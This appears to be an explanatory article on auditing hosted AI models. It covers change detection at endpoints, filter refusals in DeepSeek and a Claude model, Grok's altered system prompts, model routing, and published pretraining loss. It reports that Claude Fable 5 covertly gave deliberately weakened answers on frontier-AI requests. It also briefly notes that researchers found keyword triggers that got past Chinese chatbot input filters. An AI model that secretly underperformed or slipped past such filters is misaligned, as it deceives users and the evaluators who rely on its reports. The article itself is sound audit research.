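Low temperatures make these prompts extremely sensitive to small changes in logits. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and so a 50% chance each, and an update raises one logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's chance rises to only 50.2%. At 0.01 it rises to 73%, and at 0.001 to more than 99.99%. At 0.001, an auditor would see two different answers before the update and practically always the same one afterwards. If one token's logit had started 1 higher than the other's, the model would output that token nearly every time at these low temperatures both before and after the update, so the auditor would see no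 change.

The paper proves this more generally, using a signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change *h* in the model's weights:

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2(h)=\frac{1}{T^2}\,h^{\top}J^{\top}\Sigma J\,h$$

*J* describes how the logits respond to changes in the weights, and Σ describes the randomness of the output at temperature *T*. If a prompt has a single most likely next token, the output loses its randomness so quickly as the temperature approaches zero that the ratio also falls to zero. If tokens tie for most likely, the randomness remains, and dividing by *T*² makes the ratio grow without limit for almost any change in the weights.

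To find border inputs, the auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Rounding creates exact ties that in theory should almost never occur, and the batch effects described above help make the answers vary. The auditor then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later checks each input with three new requests.

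On variants of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of about 0.9, close to that of log-probability tracking, for $2.20 a year. That price covers 15 requests an hour, so it is not comparable with the $0.14 above, which covers one request an hour. For the same price, model equality testing at a temperature of zero reached an AUC of 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

The researchers found at least one border input on 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study. The two studies used different endpoints and alarm rules, and eight is a small number, but the higher rate fits the suspicion that the earlier rule missed many changes.

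One of the eight changes has a public explanation. According to Together AI's changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. B3IT had therefore detected a real replacement. A customer who did not read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

B3IT extends monitoring to many endpoints that don't return log-probabilities, but it has trouble with hidden reasoning. Amazon's versions of gpt-oss reason before answering and don't show the reasoning, so the auditor never sees the first token the model produces. Auditors would face the same problem with the many closed reasoning models that hide their reasoning.

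### Deterministic inference

Providers could remove most of the variation at its source. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant GPU programs so that they add numbers in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were then identical. With the rewritten programs, a server with one GPU and a smaller model took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests, up from 26.

In January 2026, the slowdown from deterministic inference was still a serious obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes another way to make inference deterministic, measured a 56% drop in a server's output when one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch had to use the slower programs. The paper suggests that this may be why operators mostly reserve deterministic inference for debugging and verification. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that later versions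 in vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, are faster but still cause noticeable slowdowns.

If a provider used deterministic inference on fixed hardware and software, an auditor could replace the statistical test with a check for exact equality, and a single different digit would be enough to detect a change. The auditor still couldn't identify the cause from that digit, since new hardware could alter it as easily as new weights. B3IT would need adjusting because each prompt would always get the same answer at a temperature of zero, so the auditor would have to search for border inputs at a slightly higher temperature.

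## Telling a filter's refusals from the model's in DeepSeek and hosted APIs

Monitoring can show that an endpoint's output has changed, but not which component changed it. Refusals pose the same problem, because they can look identical on the screen whether the developer trained the model to refuse or a separate filter blocked the question or removed the answer.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave outsiders an unusually good chance to tell a filter's refusals from the model's. From January 2025 they could use it through the company's app, its API, other hosts or the downloaded weights, and these routes had different layers around the model. R1 also avoided many questions about Chinese politics, so they had many refusals to compare.

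### Answers that disappeared in the app

Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that when users of DeepSeek's app or website asked R1 about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, information about the 1989 massacre began to appear, then vanished. A stock message replaced it: "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." Answers about the Uyghurs in Xinjiang disappeared in the same way. The German broadcaster DW saw an answer about Taiwan vanish within seconds.

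These withdrawals are strong evidence of an output filter. A language model can only add tokens to its reply, so some other program must have deleted the text.

Refusals that appear from the start are harder to attribute to either the filter or the model. Radio Free Asia's *How does DeepSeek answer sensitive questions about China?* (2025) reports that the chatbot gave the "beyond my current scope" message when asked in English whether Xi Jinping is a dictator. In reply to another question, it called itself "an AI assistant designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". Researchers later got the second wording from the open-weight R1, so it probably came from the model. But wording is only a clue, because models and filters can both produce the same stock phrases.

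Meyer also tried a distilled version of R1 on a laptop, since the full R1 is too large for one. This much smaller model, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. But the comparison changed the model as well as the layers around it, so it doesn't show that the censorship was all in the app. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) cites a similar observation by the writer Kevin Xu, that DeepSeek-V3 would discuss Tiananmen and Xi when people ran it on their own computers. V3 is also a different model from R1.

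### Refusals that remain in the weights

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1 itself. They gathered questions about sensitive topics in China from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that at least one of three other models flagged as harmful. Of the rest, they kept the about 10,030 questions that R1 avoided. The paper states that every experiment used open-weight models, but it does not name the host that ran R1.

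Only 2.7% of R1's replies to these questions were open refusals. The rest were stock statements favourable to China, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. An auditor who searched the replies for "sorry" or "cannot" would have missed nearly all the censorship. The section where R1 normally writes its reasoning was empty in both kinds of reply.

The researchers kept only the questions that R1 avoided, so this collection can't show how often R1 avoids such questions. To measure that, they asked R1 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 avoided all 30 questions on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

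They also put the original 10,030 questions to other models:

| Model | Access route | Questions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Microsoft's Azure | 13.4% |
| Distilled R1, 8 billion parameters | Researchers' own GPUs | 0.25% |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Run locally | 13 clear refusals (0.13%) |

The second row confirms that the laptop comparison is flawed. The distilled model answered almost everything R1 had avoided, so it would have seemed uncensored even if DeepSeek's app had no filter.

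The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found political bias in DeepSeek's models when it tested R1, an updated R1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' APIs. V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, overall, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the US models.

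Ticong concludes that the censorship is part of the model, since no external service was involved. The inference is sound, but CAISI's score counts narratives, not refusals, so it supports the finding about R1's stock statements more directly than the one about its open refusals.

There is less evidence about DeepSeek's newer models. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that V4 Flash, released in 2026, still refused sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China. CAISI's published evaluation of the larger V4 Pro contains no censorship results.

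### What a comparison can prove

If a refusal disappears when the auditor removes a layer and changes nothing else, the layer caused it. If the refusal persists in the bare model, training is enough to cause it. An auditor with only the app sees the top row of this table and can't tell its two cells apart:

| | Weights answer | Weights refuse |
|---|---|---|
| App refuses | A layer in the app is responsible, but the auditor may blame training | Training is enough to cause the refusal, but the auditor may blame the filter |
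| App answers | No refusal to explain | The app's instructions, search results or model version changed the answer |

QwQ-32B belongs in the top left cell. It refused almost nothing when run locally, but Naseh and colleagues found that Alibaba's website was much stricter. A company that had tested only the website might have rejected weights that suited its needs. R1's refusals belong in the top right cell whenever the app refuses too. The opposite mistake is more likely there, because a company that had read about the vanishing answers might download R1 and expect no censorship.

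Even when a question is refused on both routes, the app's filter may have blocked it before the model ran. If so, removing only the filter or only the model's refusal training wouldn't stop the app's refusal, because the other would still cause it.

Comparing refusal rates gives an estimate of how many refusals come from the model and how many from the filter. Suppose the model refuses 40% of a set of questions when run directly from its weights, and the app refuses 85%. If the model behaves identically in both places, the filter blocks 75% of the answers the model would have given, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.85.

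The model may behave differently in the app and as open weights, though. In the app, R1 began an answer about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, but the open-weight R1 refused when Naseh and colleagues asked for the same thing. The cause might be chance, slightly different wording, a system prompt or the app's web search, and neither source tested these. An auditor needs to sample the same prompt repeatedly on each route, with as many settings matched as possible.

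Language is one of those settings. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 avoided 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. Other models' answers also vary by language. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot's model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English.

The local copy must also run properly, as the hosting errors described earlier show. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI used DeepSeek's recommended settings, including its system prompt, and reproduced the company's own score on a science test before relying on its results. Matching the score would catch a badly broken setup, but it doesn't guarantee that refusals are unaffected.

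### Finding filters from outside

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) were largely able to study filters separately from the models through ordinary websites, though Casper and colleagues consider this impossible with black-box access. In March 2025 they put 80 questions to five Chinese chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated each version five times. They recorded both the text on the screen and the data that the servers sent to their browser.

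DeepSeek's website, which was running V3 with search enabled, blocked 88 of the 240 versions at least once, and 230 of 1,200 attempts overall. About 62% of these blocks came after the server had begun sending an answer, often when it had sent nearly all of the text. The rest came before the model started its answer, either immediately or after a web search.

The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions all five times. Output blocks were much less regular, and across the five services only 29 of 349 output-blocked questions met an output block every time. This makes sense because an output filter reacts to the model's wording, which can change each time a question is asked. An auditor who asks each question once will therefore miss many output blocks.

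The services also differed in how openly they marked a block:

| Service | Input block | Output block |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Finish reason "content_filter" | Finish reason "content_filter" instead of "stop" |
| Qwen | HTTP status 400, with an error naming the input stage | Error naming the output stage |
| Kimi | Content-filter message | Content-filter message |
| Doubao | Stock refusal sent as ordinary text, with a pop-up | Answer breaks off into the stock refusal, with a pop-up |
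| Baidu | Pop-up suggesting another topic | Full answer sent, but mostly hidden on the screen |

Qwen returned the HTTP status code 400, which means that the server rejected the request, but DeepSeek and Kimi returned 200, the code for success, even when they blocked the question. A program that checks only the status code would record those blocks as normal replies. Doubao's method is worse for auditors who save only the text, because its filter's refusal looks like something the model wrote. DeepSeek's input blocks also look like the model's writing on the screen, and the filter is visible only in the data sent to the browser.

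Casper and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Ablove and colleagues found where the filters acted, and how consistently, without access to the models' inner workings. They also identified combinations of keywords that triggered the input filters, and got the models to respond to the questions those filters had blocked. But they depended on information the services happened to send, and for Doubao and Baidu they had to infer blocks from indirect signs.

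Comparing answers with and without the filters is more direct, but the auditor needs either the weights or a provider willing to switch the filters off. Casper and colleagues' claim holds for an ordinary customer of a closed model whose provider doesn't report filter blocks.

### Refusals with no tokens

Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. They used a two-urn game to study how far models trust people who are described differently. One urn contains mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip from an unknown urn, and another participant reports the colour of a second chip. The model then estimates how reliable the report is, on a scale from 0 to 1.

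If a share *p* of the red urn's chips are red, and the same share of the blue urn's are blue, a report of "red" with reliability *q* changes the log-odds of the red urn by:

$$\ell(q)=\log\frac{(1-p)+q(2p-1)}{p-q(2p-1)}$$

With *p* at 0.7 and even prior odds, a report with reliability 0.8 raises the probability of the red urn to 62%. A report with reliability 0.5 leaves it at 50%, so choosing 0.5 amounts to ignoring the participant.

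The researchers varied only the participant's description, such as "a Black male professor" or "another participant, who is left-handed". They ran ten model configurations 660 times each. They recorded a refusal in 54% of Fable 5.1's sessions. When they sent the prompt about the Black male professor directly ten times, nine replies contained no tokens and the tenth was a fragment.

With so few tries, the true rate of empty replies to that prompt could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. The main experiment provides better evidence of a difference by race, with refusals for 66% of participants described as Black and 41% of those described as white. The tasks were the same for every description, so the description must have caused the difference, whichever component acted on it.

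The cause of the refusals is much less clear. The paper attributes them to a safety layer that is not visible to the model, so asking Fable 5.1 to explain them would be pointless. An empty reply could come from an input filter that stopped the model from running or an output filter that discarded the text before sending any. The single fragment suggests that the model had started writing in that case, but a technical fault, rather than a filter, could have cut the text off.

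The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if Anthropic's API marked it as one, or if it was unreadable and no longer than 30 tokens. Some of the counted refusals may therefore be technical failures.

The layer's trigger is also unclear. Many sessions with race words got through, so the layer did not block every mention of race. In another version of the game, which scored the model's estimates for accuracy, none of 120 sessions with Black or white participants ended in a refusal, so the trigger must depend on more of the prompt than the description. Anthropic could identify the trigger by checking its logs or running the same prompts without the filter, but the researchers could do neither.

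### What missing answers do to a bias estimate

Most of the paper is about a different kind of non-answer, in which the model replies but gives a reliability of exactly 0.5. The researchers call this declining, and they use "invisibilization" for it, not for the API refusals. Declining seems to be a separate decision rather than mild distrust, because at most 1.4% of any configuration's estimates fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

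These declines show how much a bias estimate can depend on the treatment of non-answers. An auditor can leave them out, or include them as 0.5:

| Model and reasoning effort | Declined, Black | Declined, white | Trust gap without declines | Trust gap with declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | +0.04 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | −0.01 | +0.055 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.050 |

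A positive gap means more trust in participants described as Black. For both GPT-5.6 models, the choice reverses the direction of the gap. Including the declines can still hide a difference, because two opposite effects can cancel out. Luna declined the Black male professor in 27% of sessions and the white male professor in 10%, but both had an average reliability of 0.77.

An API refusal is harder to handle because there is no number to include. Suppose an auditor asks a yes-or-no question about 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the API refuses at the rates recorded for Fable 5.1:

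| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27 | 47 |
| No | 7 | 12 |
| Refused | 66 | 41 |

The model appears fair on the answered requests, where 79% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants get a yes. The refused requests could have gone either way, so the true gap across all requests could be anything from 61 points against Black applicants to 46 points in their favour.

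The researchers used a narrower method, called Lee bounds, for the model's own declines. It assumes that describing someone as Black never makes the model more likely to answer. The auditor removes the surplus answers from the group with more of them, once by dropping the highest and once by dropping the lowest, to get the two bounds. In the example, the auditor removes 25 of the 59 answers about white applicants, and the gap could then be anywhere from 21 points against Black applicants to 15 points in their favour. These bounds cover only applicants who would get an answer under either description. For Luna at high effort, the bounds on the extra trust in Black participants were 0.010 and 0.092, so the advantage remained when the model made an assessment.

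Matched guise probing has a similar weakness. It scores each pair of texts by comparing two probabilities, so if a filter blocks one text, the auditor loses the whole pair. If the filter reacts to the same dialect features that produce the strongest stereotypes, the remaining pairs will make the model look less biased than it is.

A refusal is missing data in an audit of the model, because it hides the answer, but it is a result in an audit of the service. A 25-point difference in refusals between Black and white applicants is unequal treatment even if the model never saw the question. To report both results, an auditor needs to save the status information with every reply and count refusals separately for each group.

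## System prompt changes in Grok on X

Unlike blocking a reply, changing the system prompt can alter a chatbot's answers without leaving a visible gap, so users may blame the model. This happened three times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own website and also replies publicly to users' posts on the social network X.

### Three incidents in 2025

In February, days after xAI released Grok 3, users found a line in its system prompt that read "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The Decoder (2025) reported that the line was among the chatbot's search instructions. While it was in place, Grok left such sources out of its answers. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) quotes xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, who said that an employee had added the line without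 asking anyone for confirmation. Users could find the line because xAI let them see Grok's prompts, and xAI removed it once they pointed it out.

The second change came on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, according to an xAI post that Neowin reproduced. Someone altered the prompt of the bot on X, and Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said only that the new instruction "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company called the change unauthorised but did not name the person who had got around its review process to make it. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the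 clock.

The July incident is harder to reconstruct. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). According to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), xAI also added an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the posts and restricted the bot to replying with images (PinkNews, 2025, *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself*).

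In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI attributed the posts to an update "upstream of the @grok bot" rather than to the two published lines, which had looked like the obvious cause. The company said the update had been active for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update contained old code that made Grok susceptible to other users' posts, including extremist ones. One of the instructions that xAI said Grok had received by accident, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

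Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that this wording appears nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Anyone who relied on the published prompt would have found a plausible cause, but not the one xAI gave. Both causes may have contributed. Outsiders have only xAI's word for its explanation, and an accident is less embarrassing for the company than an instruction it chose to add.

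### What different audits would have found

| Audit | February | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions sent through the API | Probably nothing | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| Questions to Grok itself during the incident | A change only on topics related to the instruction | A change even on unrelated topics | A change, perhaps depending on nearby posts |
| Reading the available prompt | The instruction | No published prompt to check | A different instruction from the one xAI blamed |

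The top row assumes that xAI did not make the same changes to its API. According to xAI, the May and July changes were in the bot on X, so a test of the same model through the API would not have included them. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's assessment of nine AI companies, notes that xAI's published files include prompts that the company inserts ahead of API requests. An auditor who uses the API may therefore be testing Grok with a different system prompt rather than with no system prompt.

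The same limit applies to log-probabilities. Hourly tracking of the API might have detected a change if xAI had added the May instruction there. If the instruction was only in the bot on X, the auditor would have correctly found the endpoint unchanged even though Grok on X had changed.

The timing of an audit matters as much as the route used to reach the model. An accurate audit of the bot in June could still have described a system that no longer existed on 8 July. The July update was active for 16 hours. One test at a random time each week would have had less than a 10% chance of falling within that period, while one test a day would have had a two in three chance.

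### A controlled test of system prompts

The Grok incidents don't show how much each instruction contributed, because nobody outside xAI could run the same questions with and without it. In *Position is Power* (2025), Neumann, Zafar and colleagues ran a controlled comparison on six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They told each model who it was talking to, either in the system prompt ("You are talking to a socialist") or in the user's message ("I am a socialist"). They used 50 identities, covering race, religion, politics, health, trade union membership, sex and sexual orientation.

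In the first experiment, each model described all 50 groups to all 50 audiences, which makes 2,500 descriptions for each placement. A classifier then scored how negative each description was. If *s* is the score of group *j* as described to audience *i*, the measure of bias is:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\max_i s_{i,j}-\min_i s_{i,j}\right)$$

Suppose a model's kindest description of centrists, given to one audience, scores 0.1, and its harshest, given to another, scores 0.7. Centrists then contribute the difference, 0.6, to the sum. A model that described each group the same way to everyone would have a bias of zero, even if all its descriptions were harsh.

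The researchers subtracted the bias with the identity in the user's message from the bias with it in the system prompt:

| Models (smaller, larger) | Difference, smaller model | Difference, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.062 | 0.197 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message gave that identity instead, the model described centrists as people who evaluate issues case by case.

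The paper attributes the difference to the position of the information, but the wording changed too. The system prompt also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", and the user's message contained no such request. That instruction could account for some, perhaps most, of the effect. The result still matters to auditors because two sentences that users would not normally see changed the measured bias of the same model.

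The second experiment asked the models to rank four cases by priority in 40 scenarios, such as allocating an organ for transplant. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which, when there are no ties, is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Only B and C are reversed, out of six pairs, so *τ* is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

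In five of the six models, giving the identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from those produced with no identity than giving it in the user's message did. But when the prompts only hinted at the identity through the user's tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings moved further with the user's message. The evidence that system prompts have more influence is therefore weaker in the rankings than in the descriptions. All six models are also old now. Neumann and colleagues recommend including system prompts in audits, which for most products requires the operator's help.

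### Who publishes system prompts

Only two of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic and xAI, publish the system prompts of their chatbots. Willison (2026) described Anthropic in April as the only major lab to do so. Here is what the companies publish:

| Company | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, with past versions | Versions for web search, instructions for tools, prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork |
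| xAI | Prompts for Grok on its website, on X and in the API, last updated in 2025 | Any later changes |
| OpenAI | Instructions for its coding agent, Codex | Prompts for ChatGPT |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | None found by the Future of Life Institute | Prompts for their deployed models |

The age of xAI's files may explain the disagreement about how many companies publish. In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page listed 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to its prompts. The page does not show whether xAI had kept the same prompts for almost ten months or had stopped publishing changes. At the time of the July 2025 incident, xAI was updating the files by hand. Willison recommended a system that would automatically publish each new prompt when it took effect.

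Regular publication of system prompts helps auditors find the cause of a change. Willison compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found a new section that forbids drawing well-known characters. Fable 5.1 then refused to put Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner. An auditor who saw more of these refusals in the app might have attributed them to the new model's training, but the new section is a simpler explanation. The auditor could test it by sending the same request through the API with and without that section.

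### Whether the published prompt is in use

Asking the chatbot is a poor way to check its system prompt. In July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, for its prompt and got only a message that it was unable to show it. Willison first treated this as a deliberate block, then added that the interface might have failed to display the prompt's formatting. Another user got text that looked like the prompt, but Willison warned that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search.

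Willison got a more useful answer from Claude Fable 5.1. The model's published prompt does not mention a tool for ending conversations, but the answer included detailed rules for using one. According to the answer, Anthropic also adds separate blocks of instructions for features such as memory, web search and file creation. This fits what Anthropic discloses about unpublished versions, but a model's account of its own prompt can be wrong, so it is better treated as a lead to check than as proof.

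A stronger check would be to send the same questions to the app and to the API, with the published prompt added to the API requests, and compare the replies statistically. Gao and colleagues used this approach on hosts. If the replies matched over many varied questions, the published prompt would probably be close to the one in use. But the test could still miss a rule about a topic it did not cover. A test about loans, for example, would have missed the February instruction. If the replies differed, the cause could be an outdated prompt or anything else the app adds.

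### Retrieved text, memory and routing

Even a complete and current system prompt is only part of the model's input. In the July incident, xAI blamed other users' posts as well as the added instructions, so an auditor would have needed those posts to reproduce the replies. A week later, xAI added an instruction to correct a related fault that led Grok 4 to give its surname as Hitler. Willison (2025) quotes the instruction, which told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, "even if search results are about Grok". Memory causes a similar problem, because two people who ask the same question may have different saved details in their prompts.

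The app may also send the question to a different model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the ChatGPT version used a router to choose between models (Fortune, 2025). By September, ChatGPT could also switch models for a single message on a sensitive or emotional topic. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. An auditor who does not ask after every message could attribute one model's answers to another.

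Routing caused this kind of confusion in tests of Claude Fable 5 in 2026. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that classifiers screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused flagged prompts unless the evaluator had turned on the same fallback. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had produced each answer.

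The result could depend on how these cases were counted. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the evaluation company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. Opus 4.8 accounted for the 37.62-point difference, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The same choice changed the score on Vals AI's overall index by only 0.22 points, so the problem was very hard to see from the average alone.

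Leaving out the flagged questions doesn't give a fair score either, because the classifiers flag questions by subject and the remaining ones may be easier or harder. An auditor can report both scores and the share of questions that each model answered. That share may vary between users. For the later Claude Opus 5, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that saved memories, files and search results can trigger a switch to Opus 4.8, as can the question itself.

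Fable 5 initially had a further restriction that users could not see in any log or notice. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier AI models. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, its safety documentation, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologised within a day of the release and decided to make the restriction visible. Despite the small share of traffic affected, an evaluator measuring how well Fable 5 could help with AI research would have sent exactly the requests that triggered the restriction.

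## Published pretraining loss and what it takes to check it

System prompts, filters and routers don't affect a model's pretraining loss. Developers measure it by feeding test text themselves to a base model, which has learned to predict text but hasn't been trained as an assistant. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published these figures, which AI companies had rarely shared. Outsiders can't repeat either measurement because they have neither the base models nor the test texts.

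### From log-probabilities to perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model the start of the sentence, looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, and does the same for every token in the text. For *N* predicted tokens, the pretraining loss is the average negative log-probability:

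$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.1, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 2.303, 0.693 and 3.912, and their average, 2.303, is the loss. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, which is 10 here. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore also called log-perplexity, and it is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

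Both figures are averages per token, so they depend on how the tokenizer splits the text. Here are two invented models that predict the same 100 bytes of text (a byte is one plain English character):

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25 | 20 |
| Loss per token | 1.0 nats | 1.2 nats |
| Perplexity | 2.72 | 3.32 |
| Loss for the whole text | 25 nats | 24 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.361 | 0.346 |

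Model A has the lower loss per token, but Model B predicts the text better. Its tokens are longer, so each one is harder to predict, but there are fewer of them. To compare the two, an evaluator divides the total loss by the number of bytes *B*, which is the same for both models, and converts nats to bits:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{N\,L}{B\,\ln 2}$$

This also measures compression. A program can store a token of probability *p* in about −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions allow smaller files. The 100 bytes take up 800 bits uncompressed, about 36 bits with Model A's predictions and about 35 with Model B's.

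### OpenAI's figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, gives a pretraining loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. The corresponding perplexities are 2.69, 2.48 and less than 2.23. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor and argues that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

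The test text is OpenAI's internal source code, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). A private text is useful because a model that has seen the test text in training gets an artificially low loss. In *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion with the team behind that model, a team member calls the codebase "a very good held out" because it has never been public. But outsiders can't examine the code either, so they can't tell, for example, how much of it engineers copied from open-source projects that the models may have seen.

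Pachocki also proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular abilities, they miss improvements made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. (Some of any text is unpredictable, so the loss can never reach zero.)

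Limits would also change what an auditor has to look for. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason to understate its loss, but being close to a limit would give it a reason to overstate the loss.

### The faster fall in 2026

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They plotted the 13 models' losses against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit.

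The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

Such a sharp bend could come partly from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and that the chart may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer, longer tokens. If it needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 per GPT-4 token. The improvement over GPT-4 would then be about 0.05 instead of less than 0.01, and the early years would look less flat. The switch could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

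The choice of text could matter too. If OpenAI's recent models trained on a larger share of code, their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other writing. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence against this explanation. It reports the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, and the three sets of results correlated strongly. But none of those models came from the series in OpenAI's chart, and a strong correlation across many developers' models doesn't rule out a change in one company's training data.

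According to the blogger thezvi, the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

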